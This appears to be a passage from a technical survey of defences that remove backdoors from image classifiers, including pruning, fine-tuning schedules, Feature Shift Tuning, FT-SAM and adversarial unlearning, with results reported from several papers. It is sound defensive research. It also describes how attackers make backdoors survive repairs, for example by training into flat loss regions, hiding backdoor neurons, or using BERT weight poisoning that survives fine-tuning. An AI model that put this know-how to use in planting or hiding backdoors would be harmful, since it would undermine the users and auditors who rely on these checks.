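F_k(x) is the output of channel k for image x, and t(x) is the same image with the trigger added. A channel scores zero if the trigger does not change its output. Only someone who has the trigger can calculate the score, so it is useful for research but not as a repair method.

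In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a channel's trigger-activated change correlated strongly with its Lipschitz bound. Some layers contained a few channels with extremely high trigger-activated change, and most of these also had abnormally high Lipschitz bounds.

The measure shows how much a channel's output changes, but not whether the change pushes the network's prediction towards the target class. For example, a channel that detects bright corners would react to a white patch even in a clean network. A high score therefore suggests that a channel may contribute to the backdoor, but confirming this requires removing the channel and measuring ASR.

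### Unlearning the ordinary task

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) look for backdoor neurons by damaging the network and partly repairing it. The defender first trains the network on clean images to raise the loss instead of lowering it, until accuracy drops to chance (10% on CIFAR-10). The defender then freezes the damaged weights and brings the clean loss back down by learning a mask value between 0 and 1 for each channel. Finally, the defender prunes the channels with low mask values from the original network.

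Reverse training, the first step, can change every weight, while the masks in the second step can only scale whole channels. This restriction is necessary because a second step that could change every weight would simply undo the first.

Li and colleagues believe that reverse training mostly erases the clean neurons and spares the backdoor ones, which the recovery step then adapts for the ordinary task. But they also observe that the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the target class, which lets the defender identify that class and suggests a simpler explanation. If some channels push all images towards the target class, turning those channels down is an obvious way to lower the clean loss. This would also explain why learning the masks without first damaging the network had almost no effect on ASR, since those channels do no harm on clean images in the intact network.

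Using 500 clean images, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning cut the average ASR across twelve CIFAR-10 attacks from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average ASR of 14.25% and an accuracy of 90.64% in the same tests, but it did better against the Input-Aware attack, with an ASR of 9.20% compared with 15.24% for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

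Pruning only 41 neurons removed the BadNets backdoor, but the result depended on the mask threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, Li and colleagues pruned 23 neurons and ASR was still 81%. At 0.70, they pruned 41 and ASR fell to 0.2%. Clean accuracy fell only from 92.80% to 92.22%, so a defender would see almost no sign of the difference. Their rule is to keep pruning until accuracy has dropped by about 2 points, which resembles the rule in fine-pruning and has the same weakness.

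Lin and colleagues use the first half of this procedure and draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They trained backdoored networks in reverse on clean images, and separately on triggered images until the trigger stopped working. For each neuron k, they added up how far its weights had moved:

change_k = Σ over i of |θ′_ki − θ_ki|

where θ_ki is weight i of the neuron before reverse training and θ′_ki is the same weight afterwards. The neurons that moved most in one kind of reverse training also tended to move most in the other. A defender can therefore find the neurons tied to the backdoor using clean images alone, by looking for the ones that change most. On the account given by Li and colleagues, reverse training should leave those neurons largely unchanged.

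The evidence favours Lin and colleagues. They found that reverse training on clean images raised the neurons' response to triggered images but only slightly changed their response to clean ones. This agrees with the damaged network's preference for the target class, and with Wu and Wang's finding that harmful perturbations also make the network predict that class. Strengthening the backdoor seems to be an easy way to make a backdoored network misclassify clean images.

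Lin and colleagues also ranked neurons by trigger-activated change and measured how much each method's ranking overlapped with this one. At every proportion of neurons they tried, the ranking by weight change overlapped more than the rankings by average activation, the Lipschitz bound or the masks of the other two methods.

Their repair selects the 15% of neurons that changed most. Among all the weights of those neurons, it zeroes the 70% that changed most, then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on large gradients. Zeroing individual weights preserves more accuracy on the ordinary task than removing whole neurons. When the researchers zeroed just enough to bring the BadNets ASR to almost nothing, accuracy was 80.94% with individual weights zeroed and 69.53% with whole neurons removed.

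Fine-tuning then restores accuracy to about 91% but also restores some of the backdoor. For Blended, ordinary fine-tuning raised ASR from zero to 6.39%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 2.61%. Over eight CIFAR-10 attacks, the complete repair left an average ASR of 2.18%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%, but the rise came entirely from Input-Aware, SIG and WaNet, whose models started with relatively low accuracy.

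### Comparing a channel's size with its usefulness

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) builds on the effect of weight decay. Most networks are trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks weights, so a channel normally has large weights only if the network needs them. A backdoor channel needs large weights for the trigger but contributes little to clean accuracy, so its weights are larger than its apparent usefulness would suggest. The researchers also removed channels one at a time and found that removing some of them raised both the clean loss and the backdoor loss, which is further evidence that the two tasks can share channels.

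The basic repair learns masks that keep the clean loss low while penalising the total size of the remaining channels. This was enough against BadNets and WaNet. Some more advanced attacks produce smaller backdoor channels that look like unused ones. To expose these, the defender first shrinks the clean neurons by raising the clean loss under weight decay. A third step identifies channels that matter for accuracy and protects them from pruning. The approach assumes the model was trained with weight decay or something similar, which an attacker who controls the training can leave out.

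### How the methods did in later tests

Each of these papers reports very good results for its own method. The table shows the average ASR remaining on CIFAR-10 in each original paper and in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, who used two network designs.

| Repair | Original paper | Retest on PreAct-ResNet18 | Retest on VGG19-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 36.5% | 0.9% |
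| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | 2.8% | 78.0% | 52.6% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 5.0% | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Unlearning weight changes | 2.2% and 5.1% | Same experiments | Same experiments |

Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the sets of attacks differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, other groups had already found Adversarial Neuron Pruning weaker than first reported. Zheng and colleagues measured an average ASR of 18.23% after using it, with 86.22% on a version of BadNets in which every class has a different target.

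Different triggers may explain part of the gap. In the retest, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an ASR of 1.32% for Input-Aware and 2.22% for WaNet, but 84.90% for Blended. Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% for Blended, but they blended random noise into the images, while Lin and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture.

Tuning may account for more of it. Like Li and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues tuned the competing defences for their best performance. Lin and colleagues ran most defences with the settings that BackdoorBench recommends, which is closer to what a defender without the trigger can do. The exception was Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which they gave 0.5% of the clean data because it had failed with the usual 5%. Its inventors had also found that more clean data could ruin accuracy.

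### Where sensitivity stops working

Low poisoning rates are a serious problem. Li and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with fewer and fewer poisoned images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Poisoned images | No repair | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 93.40% / 100% | 91.61% / 0.53% | 92.22% / 0.20% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 92.59% / 100% | 78.83% / 1.63% | 90.26% / 0.32% |
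| 500 (1%) | 92.67% / 99.96% | 59.42% / 75.80% | 84.80% / 5.29% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 92.36% / 99.18% | 14.42% / 0% | 56.32% / 0% |

The paper labels the last row 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%. The zeros in that row are not successes, because a network that classifies 14% of clean images correctly is barely better than chance and no longer responds to the trigger because it has lost most of its ability to classify. Fine-tuning after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning raised accuracy only to 77.29%.

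Li and colleagues suspect that backdoor neurons are harder to tell from clean ones when few images are poisoned. The method of Lin and colleagues also became less effective at a 1% poisoning rate, which they suggest is because the weights of the backdoor neurons change less noticeably. Channel-Lipschitz pruning was affected least in its inventors' tests, where the worst case was a clean-label attack at 1% that kept an ASR of about 10%. Poisoning fewer images does little to weaken an attack, since 250 were enough here for an ASR above 99%.

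Attacks that involve more neurons are also harder to prune. In tests by Li and colleagues, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 42 neurons for Blended and 199 for an attack called FC. FC optimises its poisoned images so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of clean images. After pruning, FC's ASR was still 74.75%, and accuracy had fallen by more than 12 points. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed 155 neurons and reduced FC's ASR to 1.80%.

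An attacker can also train a model to evade the pruning criterion. Li and colleagues perturbed the backdoor neurons that their own method had found, then fine-tuned the model to make those neurons less conspicuous. This lowered the attack's ASR to 73.36% before any repair, but Adversarial Neuron Pruning then reduced the ASR only to 54.01%, while Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced it to 18.09%.

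How well pruning works depends as much on the network's design as on the attack. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed the BadNets backdoor but lowered accuracy from 76.74% to 34.31%, and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning lowered it to 65.62%. Lin and colleagues found that Reconstructive Neuron Pruning lowered average accuracy on VGG19-BN from 88.09% to 61.64%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning worked far better on that network than on PreAct-ResNet18.

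Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of channel-Lipschitz pruning to its reliance on convolutional layers paired with batch normalisation. That can't be the whole explanation, because VGG19-BN has such pairs and its average ASR was still 52.6%. They chose both networks partly because the batch normalisation layers let every defence in the comparison run. Their version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning acts on those layers. A network without them would need the original version, which perturbs weights and constants directly and which they did not test.

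## Plain fine-tuning on clean data

In plain fine-tuning, the defender simply continues training the backdoored network on the clean set. Fine-pruning and the repair by Lin and colleagues both end with training of this kind, but here nothing comes before it. At each step, the weights θ change as follows:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L_clean(θ)

∇L_clean is the gradient of the loss on a batch of clean images, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

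The defender first chooses which layers to train. A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a final linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum w · φ(x). Full fine-tuning updates both parts, while linear probing retrains only the final layer.

The defender also chooses the learning rate, its schedule, and the number of epochs. Data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, makes a small clean set harder to memorise. But the altered images still do not contain the unknown trigger, so training on them does not directly teach the network to ignore it.

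### Why the clean loss ignores the backdoor

Wei, Liu and Zha write out the objective that a defender would ideally use in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*:

minimise L_clean(θ) − L_bd(θ)

L_bd, the backdoor loss, is the network's loss on triggered images labelled with the target label. It is low as long as the backdoor works. A defender without the trigger cannot calculate it, so fine-tuning minimises only the first term, the clean loss. Two networks with the same clean loss therefore score equally well, even if one has a backdoor. Fine-tuning removes the backdoor only if the changes that lower the clean loss happen to disrupt it. Neurons that never activate on the clean set receive no gradient.

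The outcome therefore depends on how far the weights move. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker's training has already minimised the backdoor loss, so its gradient is zero. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by d, the backdoor loss rises by roughly

L_bd(θ + d) − L_bd(θ) ≈ ½ · dᵀHd

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples the rise. As an invented example, suppose a small move raises the backdoor loss from 0 to 0.02. The network still assigns triggered images to the target class with about 98% confidence. A move twice as large gives a loss of 0.08 and a confidence of about 92%. A move ten times as large would give a loss of 2 and a confidence of about 14%, if the approximation still held that far away.

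Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the available clean data and measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. When they continued along the same line, up to twice the original distance, ASR fell sharply while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had stopped not far short of weights without a working backdoor, because going further would hardly have reduced the clean loss.

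An attacker can exploit this by training the network into a flat region, where H is small and the backdoor survives larger weight changes. In the same paper, the BadNets attack success rate after fine-tuning was 26.30% at the lowest of three flatness settings and 71.24% at the highest.

Even when the attacker took no such precautions, results varied widely between attacks. With 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 1.48% for BadNets, 1.72% for Input-Aware and 2.37% for SIG, but 74.79% for SSBA and 96.11% for Blended.

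### When plain fine-tuning was enough

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) argues that defenders don't need repairs more elaborate than fine-tuning. It tests full fine-tuning in three settings, which differ in how the user obtains and adapts the model.

In the encoder-based setting, the user downloads a feature extractor trained without labels and builds a classifier on top of it. The BadEncoder attack trains the extractor to give triggered images nearly the same features as an image chosen by the attacker. Sha and colleagues trained an extractor on CIFAR-10 and used it to classify STL10, another ten-class photo dataset. Training only the new classifier left an ASR of 99.8%, while training the whole network reduced it to 12.7% within one epoch. Users often train the whole network anyway, in which case the repair requires no extra work.

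This result comes from one attack, which was unreliable. With an extractor trained on STL10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, ASR was only 0.2% even when the extractor was frozen. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes encoder backdoors that persist through clean fine-tuning, so the result doesn't extend to backdoored encoders in general.

In the transfer-based setting, the user takes a complete classifier, replaces its final layer and trains the network for a new task. Sha and colleagues adapted classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 or to traffic signs. Plain fine-tuning weakened most backdoors but often did not remove them completely. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch, then levelled off at around 20% and was still 22.1% after 100 epochs.

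Most repair papers study the standalone setting, in which the user keeps the model's original task and any fine-tuning is an extra step. In this setting, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean version of the entire CIFAR-10 training set. After 100 epochs, the Blended attack still had a success rate (ASR) of 97.8%, a failure that a shortage of clean data cannot explain.

### Super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the learning rate. At 0.0001, ASR stayed high for 100 epochs. At 0.1, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy also fell. They therefore designed a schedule, called super-fine-tuning, that alternates between large learning rates to disrupt the backdoor and small ones to recover accuracy.

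The learning rate starts at a base of 0.0003. In the first phase, which lasts about ten epochs, it repeatedly climbs linearly to 0.1, more than 300 times the base, and drops back. In the second phase, it moves between the base and 0.001, a lower maximum meant to limit overfitting.

In the standalone setting, fine-tuning reduced the Blended ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of about 93.7%. Sha and colleagues regard 8.1% as in line with the predictions for clean images. In the transfer-based setting, fine-tuning cut the BadNets ASR to 9.6% within three epochs. The standalone BadNets result is less certain because the paper gives figures ranging from 0.9% to 7.3%.

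Super-fine-tuning worked much better with more clean data. It left a Blended ASR of 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but 95.4% with 10% (5,000 images). An epoch on less data also contains fewer steps, so the weights may not have moved far enough partly because there were fewer large steps.

Raising the first maximum from 0.1 to 0.3 solved the problem for nearly all attacks. On CIFAR-100, with 10% of the data, it lowered the Blended ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. However, it also reduced accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% for the Blended model on CIFAR-10. A defender without the trigger would see only this loss and would have little reason to prefer 0.3.

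### What a high learning rate costs

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, which studied classifiers that their owners regularly fine-tune as the incoming images change. They updated each model 15 times and counted how many updates the backdoor survived with an ASR above 50%. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced this number to zero for all three attacks they tried, but it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%.

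A learning-rate schedule that rose from zero to 0.5 and fell back to zero avoided most of that loss. Accuracy was 91% after 15 updates, and a single update usually removed the backdoor. Training for more epochs at the ordinary rate instead took a lot of computation and was unstable. The changing images probably helped, since Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that larger changes removed the backdoor faster. A defender whose clean set resembles the original training data doesn't have that advantage.

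Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate in the final stage of their repair. A rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against the Blended and LF attacks, while 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, and their default of 0.01 was a compromise between the two.

*When the World Lies* (2026) applies the same fine-tuning to a model without a backdoor as a control. The paper studies world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. At a learning rate of 0.0001, with all the clean data, an agent using the backdoored model scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger was present. At 0.003, the two scores were 648 and 670, so the trigger no longer lowered the score. But at this higher rate, an agent using the model without a backdoor scored only 156 normally, compared with 957 at the lower rate. With less clean data, the higher rate reduced the scores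 for both models to about 50, and the trigger made little difference because the models barely worked.

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that fine-tuning the language model BERT at higher learning rates weakened backdoors but could reduce its ordinary performance. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) planted backdoors in BERT that survived fine-tuning unless the learning rate was too high for training to converge.

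### What happens as the poisoning rate falls

All of Sha and colleagues' attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied this rate from 20% to 0.5%. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 2% clean data, and looked for settings that kept clean accuracy around 92%. They tried learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03 for full fine-tuning and 0.3 to 0.7 for linear probing.

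At poisoning rates of 10% or more, both methods worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA. Linear probing did slightly better, bringing ASR below 5% while lowering accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At rates of 5% or less, both methods generally failed. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, at the two lowest rates.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No repair | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
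| BadNets, 1% | 94.52% / 100% | 94.02% / 100% | 92.12% / 99.83% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 94.79% / 100% | 94.37% / 100% | 92.56% / 99.07% |
| Blended, 1% | 95.13% / 98.12% | 94.51% / 98.98% | 92.97% / 82.36% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 94.45% / 92.46% | 94.29% / 93.72% | 92.95% / 75.99% |
| SSBA, 1% | 94.83% / 79.54% | 94.23% / 82.39% | 92.59% / 30.16% |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 94.50% / 50.20% | 94.37% / 51.67% | 92.36% / 12.69% |
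| Clean-label, 1% | 94.33% / 99.16% | 94.23% / 99.98% | 92.65% / 94.83% |
| Clean-label, 0.5% | 94.89% / 100% | 94.78% / 100% | 92.67% / 99.96% |

At 0.5%, the SSBA backdoor worked on only half of the triggered images before fine-tuning, so it is only an apparent exception. Min and colleagues found the same general pattern on two other network designs and on traffic signs.

Their explanation is that clean and backdoor features become entangled at low poisoning rates. They plotted the extractor's output for a Blended model in two dimensions. Triggered images formed a group separate from clean images of the target class at a 10% poisoning rate, but overlapped with them at 1%.

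Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so it can remove a backdoor only if those features already separate triggered images from clean images of the target class. Suppose, in a simplified example with two features, that clean images of the target class have features (1, 0) and triggered images have (0, 1). Reducing the final layer's weight on the second feature can stop it from assigning triggered images to the target class, without affecting clean images. If triggered images also have features close to (1, 0), any final layer that recognises clean images of the target class will also assign triggered images to that class.

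Min and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the final layer's weights with random ones and then fine-tuning the whole network. This erased whatever the old layer had learned about the backdoor, and the new layer was trained without any triggered images. The BadNets model with 0.5% poisoning still had an ASR of 79.32%, so the extractor must have carried much of the backdoor.

They also tried freezing the random final layer, which forced the extractor to adapt to it. Across the eight cases in the table, ASR averaged 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after full fine-tuning, and accuracy averaged 91.81%. This supports the idea that the features have to change, although the clean-label backdoor at 1% still had an ASR of 64.97%.

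Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Before any repair, their model with 5% poisoning correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the model with 10% poisoning. The first model had little left to learn, so fine-tuning would barely change its weights. The two explanations are compatible, but this one cannot account for the backdoor surviving when the final layer is replaced with a completely new one, which gives the network plenty to learn.

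In benchmark tests by Wu and colleagues, ASR after fine-tuning repairs was highest at medium poisoning rates. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that backdoors also survived longest at medium rates, although their theory for simpler, strongly convex losses predicted that more poison would always require more fine-tuning. The network may learn the backdoor only weakly at very low rates, and fine-tuning removes it more easily at high rates.

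### Why papers disagree about fine-tuning

Some papers call fine-tuning sufficient and others call it weak, but they have mostly tested different procedures under the same name. Their results are easiest to compare for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, which several of them used.

| Test | Network | Poisoning rate | Clean data | Highest learning rate | ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, plain | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 100% | 0.001 | 97.8% |
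| Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 8.1% |
| Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 95.4% |
| Wei and colleagues, plain | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 5% | BackdoorBench setting | 96.11% |
| Min and colleagues, linear probing | ResNet-18 | 10% | 2% | 0.3 to 0.7 | Below 5% |
| Min and colleagues, linear probing | ResNet-18 | 1% | 2% | 0.3 to 0.7 | 98.98% |
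| Min and colleagues, full fine-tuning | ResNet-18 | 1% | 2% | 0.01 to 0.03 | 82.36% |

The learning rate explains the contrast within Sha and colleagues' results, since the first two rows use the same network, attack and data. Their title is accurate only if "fine-tuning" includes schedules with a high peak learning rate. A high rate can also work with little data if the defender accepts the damage, as it did in Wu and Wang's tests.

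The two linear-probing rows differ because of the poisoning rate. Sha and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about a backdoor planted with 1% poisoned data.

The effect of architecture is less clear. Fine-tuning with a new final layer left an average ASR of 43.90% on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, but 1.90% on a Swin Transformer, a larger network already trained on other images, with Tiny ImageNet. The two experiments also used different datasets, attacks and shares of clean data, so the difference in ASR can't be attributed to architecture alone.

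A defender usually cannot know the poisoning rate, so a learning rate that worked in one of these tests may fail on the defender's model.

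## Fine-tuning with objectives that move the weights further

Plain fine-tuning often moves the weights too little to remove a backdoor, and a higher learning rate can reduce accuracy. Several repairs instead change the objective so that the backdoored weights are no longer a good solution. Feature Shift Tuning penalises similarity between the final layer's new and old weights. FT-SAM perturbs the weights to raise the loss, then updates them to lower the loss at the perturbed point. Adversarial unlearning alters images to mislead the network, then trains it to lower the loss on those images.

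### Replacing the final layer and keeping it different

Feature Shift Tuning developed from two experiments by Min and colleagues. Both gave the final linear layer, or head, new random weights to make the feature extractor change. FT-init then trained the whole network, while FE-tuning froze the new head and trained only the extractor. Training the extractor with the original head frozen did not change the features enough, probably because they already suited that head.

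At low poisoning rates, FE-tuning weakened backdoors much more than FT-init, which left an average ASR of 52.60% on CIFAR-10. But FE-tuning was less accurate on clean images, because the extractor has to compensate for a poor, random head. On CIFAR-100 with a Swin Transformer, FE-tuning lowered accuracy from 85.44% to 72.26%, while FT-init lowered it to 80.25%.

FT-init probably leaves more of the backdoor because the extractor starts with its old features. The quickest way to lower the clean loss is then to relearn something close to the old head. Feature Shift Tuning discourages this with a penalty:

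minimise over θ and w: L_clean(θ, w) + α · ⟨w, w_old⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here θ stands for the weights of the extractor, w for those of the new head and w_old for those of the backdoored head. Since the two heads must have the same norm, the inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ equals ‖w_old‖² times the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty is highest when the heads are identical, zero when they are at right angles and lowest when they point in opposite directions.

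Without the norm constraint, the defender could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w ever longer in the direction opposite to w_old, and the clean loss would stop mattering. In experiments, the constraint also made training more stable and let accuracy recover in fewer epochs.

The defender starts with a random head and the backdoored extractor. For each batch of clean images, the defender calculates the gradient of the clean loss, adds α · w_old to the head's gradient, updates all the weights and rescales the head to its old norm. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used α = 0.2 and trained for ten epochs on 2% of the data.

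Changing the head can change the extractor, as an invented example with two features shows. Suppose the old head's weights for the target class are (1, 0), and clean images of that class and triggered images both have features near (5, 0), so both score about 5 for the class. If the penalty turns the weights to (0, 1), both score about 0, and the clean loss rises. Training can lower the loss by moving the clean images' features to about (0, 5). The clean set contains no triggered images, so the loss doesn't directly train their features to move too. If those features stay near (5, 0), the new head no longer assigns the triggered images to the target class.

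The features of triggered images could still shift along with those of clean images, because the same extractor processes both. Min and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the features of a Blended model with 1% poisoning and found that Feature Shift Tuning had separated the triggered images from the target class. They would have preferred to push clean and triggered features apart directly, but that requires the trigger, so they used the old head as a stand-in.

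### How well Feature Shift Tuning worked

The method cut the average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate (0.3% to 5%) on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. The highest remaining ASR was 3.07%, for the Blended attack. On GTSRB, the average ASR afterwards was 0.41%.

Feature Shift Tuning reduced ASR to 0.30% for the clean-label attack at a 1% poisoning rate, which was FE-tuning's worst case on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep triggered and clean features close together, which might have defeated a repair that works by separating them. Across six versions of these attacks, the highest remaining ASR was 5.42%, and accuracy also fell by about 3 points in that case.

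The results did not depend much on α. ASR dropped below 5% as α rose from 0 to 0.1, and larger values kept it below 4% while reducing accuracy by less than 1.5 points. With only 50 clean images, the overall ASR was below 2%.

The network's design mattered more. VGG19-BN has several linear layers at the end, and applying the penalty to the last one alone failed to remove the backdoor. Min and colleagues reduced the average ASR to 6.18% by applying it to all the linear layers, but the SIG backdoor at 1% poisoning still had an ASR of 18.28%. A defender cannot measure ASR, so they would have to guess which layers to include.

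On the Swin Transformer, the penalty added little to the effect of a new head. On CIFAR-100, average ASR was 0.38% after FT-init and 0.34% after Feature Shift Tuning with α set to just 0.001. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 85.22% to 79.67%. This loss is more than five times the loss on CIFAR-10, though Min and colleagues call this kind of loss in large models slight.

### FT-SAM and large weights

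Zhu and colleagues applied plain fine-tuning to a model backdoored with the Blended attack and compared the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer before and after. Most of the neurons' weight norms barely changed, and ASR was still 82.22%. They also measured each neuron's trigger-activated change, which is how strongly the trigger alters its output. The gradients were small for every neuron and no larger for those with a high trigger-activated change, so fine-tuning was not acting specifically on the backdoor neurons.

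Those neurons did tend to have larger weight norms than the others. FT-SAM uses this by concentrating changes on large weights. It adapts sharpness-aware minimization, a general training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after small changes to them. The defender solves

min over w of [ max over ε of L_clean(w + ε) ], subject to Σ (ε_i / w_i)² ≤ ρ²

Here w stands for all of the network's weights and ε for a perturbation. The constraint measures each weight's change as a fraction of its own size, so a large weight can move further than a small one. If g_i is the gradient for weight i, the worst perturbation is approximately

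ε_i = ρ · w_i² · g_i / √( Σ_j w_j² · g_j² )

The defender adds ε to the weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update therefore needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

The table shows one update for two invented weights, 2.4 and 0.7, with ρ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, assuming each weight's gradient rises by 0.5 per unit increase in the weight.

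| Step | Large weight | Small weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 2.400 | 0.700 |
| Gradient at the start | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Perturbation | +1.152 | +0.098 |
| Gradient at the perturbed weights | 0.676 | 0.149 |
| Value after an FT-SAM update | 2.332 | 0.685 |
| Value after a plain update | 2.390 | 0.690 |

Plain fine-tuning would reduce both weights by 0.010. FT-SAM reduces the small weight by 0.015 and the large one by 0.068, almost seven times as much as plain fine-tuning.

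The formula does not always shrink large weights. If the large weight's gradient had been −0.1, the same calculation would have increased the weight by 0.068. In the experiments, though, weight norms fell overall, and the neurons with the largest norms changed most.

The method may also change the weights of some dormant neurons. A weight with no gradient is not perturbed, but perturbing earlier layers could activate its neuron on clean images. The weight's second gradient would then be nonzero, so the update would change it. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

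### Results and limits of FT-SAM

With 5% clean data and 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the average ASR across ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%, while plain fine-tuning left 38.81%. The difference was largest for attacks that had resisted plain fine-tuning, such as Blended (82.22% with plain fine-tuning, 4.91% with FT-SAM) and SSBA (90.04% and 2.80%). FT-SAM raised average clean accuracy by 0.86 points, but only because the SIG and clean-label models had started with low accuracy.

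On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after FT-SAM was 1.16%, and accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%, whereas plain fine-tuning left it at 55.75%. Reducing the clean set to 1% of CIFAR-10 hardly affected ASR, which stayed below 5% for every attack, but the Blended model's accuracy dropped from 93.44% to 90.83%.

Zhu and colleagues also used FT-SAM as the final stage of pruning methods, where it usually did better than plain fine-tuning. But pruning first can make the result worse, so a defender who has FT-SAM may do better without pruning. On the clean-label backdoor, FT-SAM left an ASR of 3.52% by itself and 33.76% after the pruning stage of fine-pruning. For SSBA, the figures were 2.80% and 14.73%.

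The main setting in sharpness-aware fine-tuning is ρ, which limits the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues used 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, and found that smaller values could leave complex backdoors partly intact. Min and colleagues tested the method at lower poisoning rates, found 2 too weak on CIFAR-10, and raised it to 8. The average ASR was still 22.09%, with 43.04% for BadNets and 84.37% for the clean-label attack at 0.5% poisoning. Min and colleagues wrote their own simplified version because the original code was not yet public, which may explain some of the gap between the two sets of results.

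### Searching for a perturbation that misleads the network

Adversarial unlearning applies the same idea to images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, and adversarial training teaches a network to classify such images correctly. It normally calculates a separate alteration for each image. A fixed trigger works on almost any image, so Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for a single perturbation δ that misleads the network on the whole clean set:

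min over θ of [ max over δ of (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ C

Here θ is the network's weights, f_θ is the network, and x_i and y_i are the n clean images and their labels. The inner search maximises the loss for the correct labels, since the defender doesn't know the target class. The outer update then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. Zeng and colleagues set C to 10. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so if they run from 0 to 1, this limit allows every number to change by about 0.18.

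The obvious procedure is to find δ, update the weights as if δ were fixed, and repeat. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a BadNets model, using an existing algorithm for finding shared perturbations, ASR fell slowly and erratically and varied a lot between runs. They point out that the algorithm adds up perturbations for individual images, which may cancel each other out. Treating δ as fixed is also justified only if δ is the worst perturbation, which a short search rarely finds.

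Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), accounts for the way δ itself depends on the weights. If H is the average loss above, the gradient for the outer update is

∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_δ H

The first term is the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed. The second estimates how the loss would change because a change in the weights alters δ. It is zero when the inner search has fully converged, because ∇_δ H is then zero, so it corrects for stopping the search early. Computing ∂δ/∂θ exactly would take too much computation, so the defender approximates it with a few steps of an iterative solver. Each round of I-BAU resets δ to 0, searches for a perturbation, computes this gradient and updates the weights.

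Adversarial unlearning is a borderline case among repairs that work without the trigger, because it resembles defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then train the network to ignore it. Those defences usually search for a small pattern for each possible target class. I-BAU also searches for a harmful pattern, δ, and Zeng and colleagues present trigger reconstruction as a special case of their formula. But I-BAU's search does not identify a target class, and δ need not resemble the trigger. The defender discards δ after each update.

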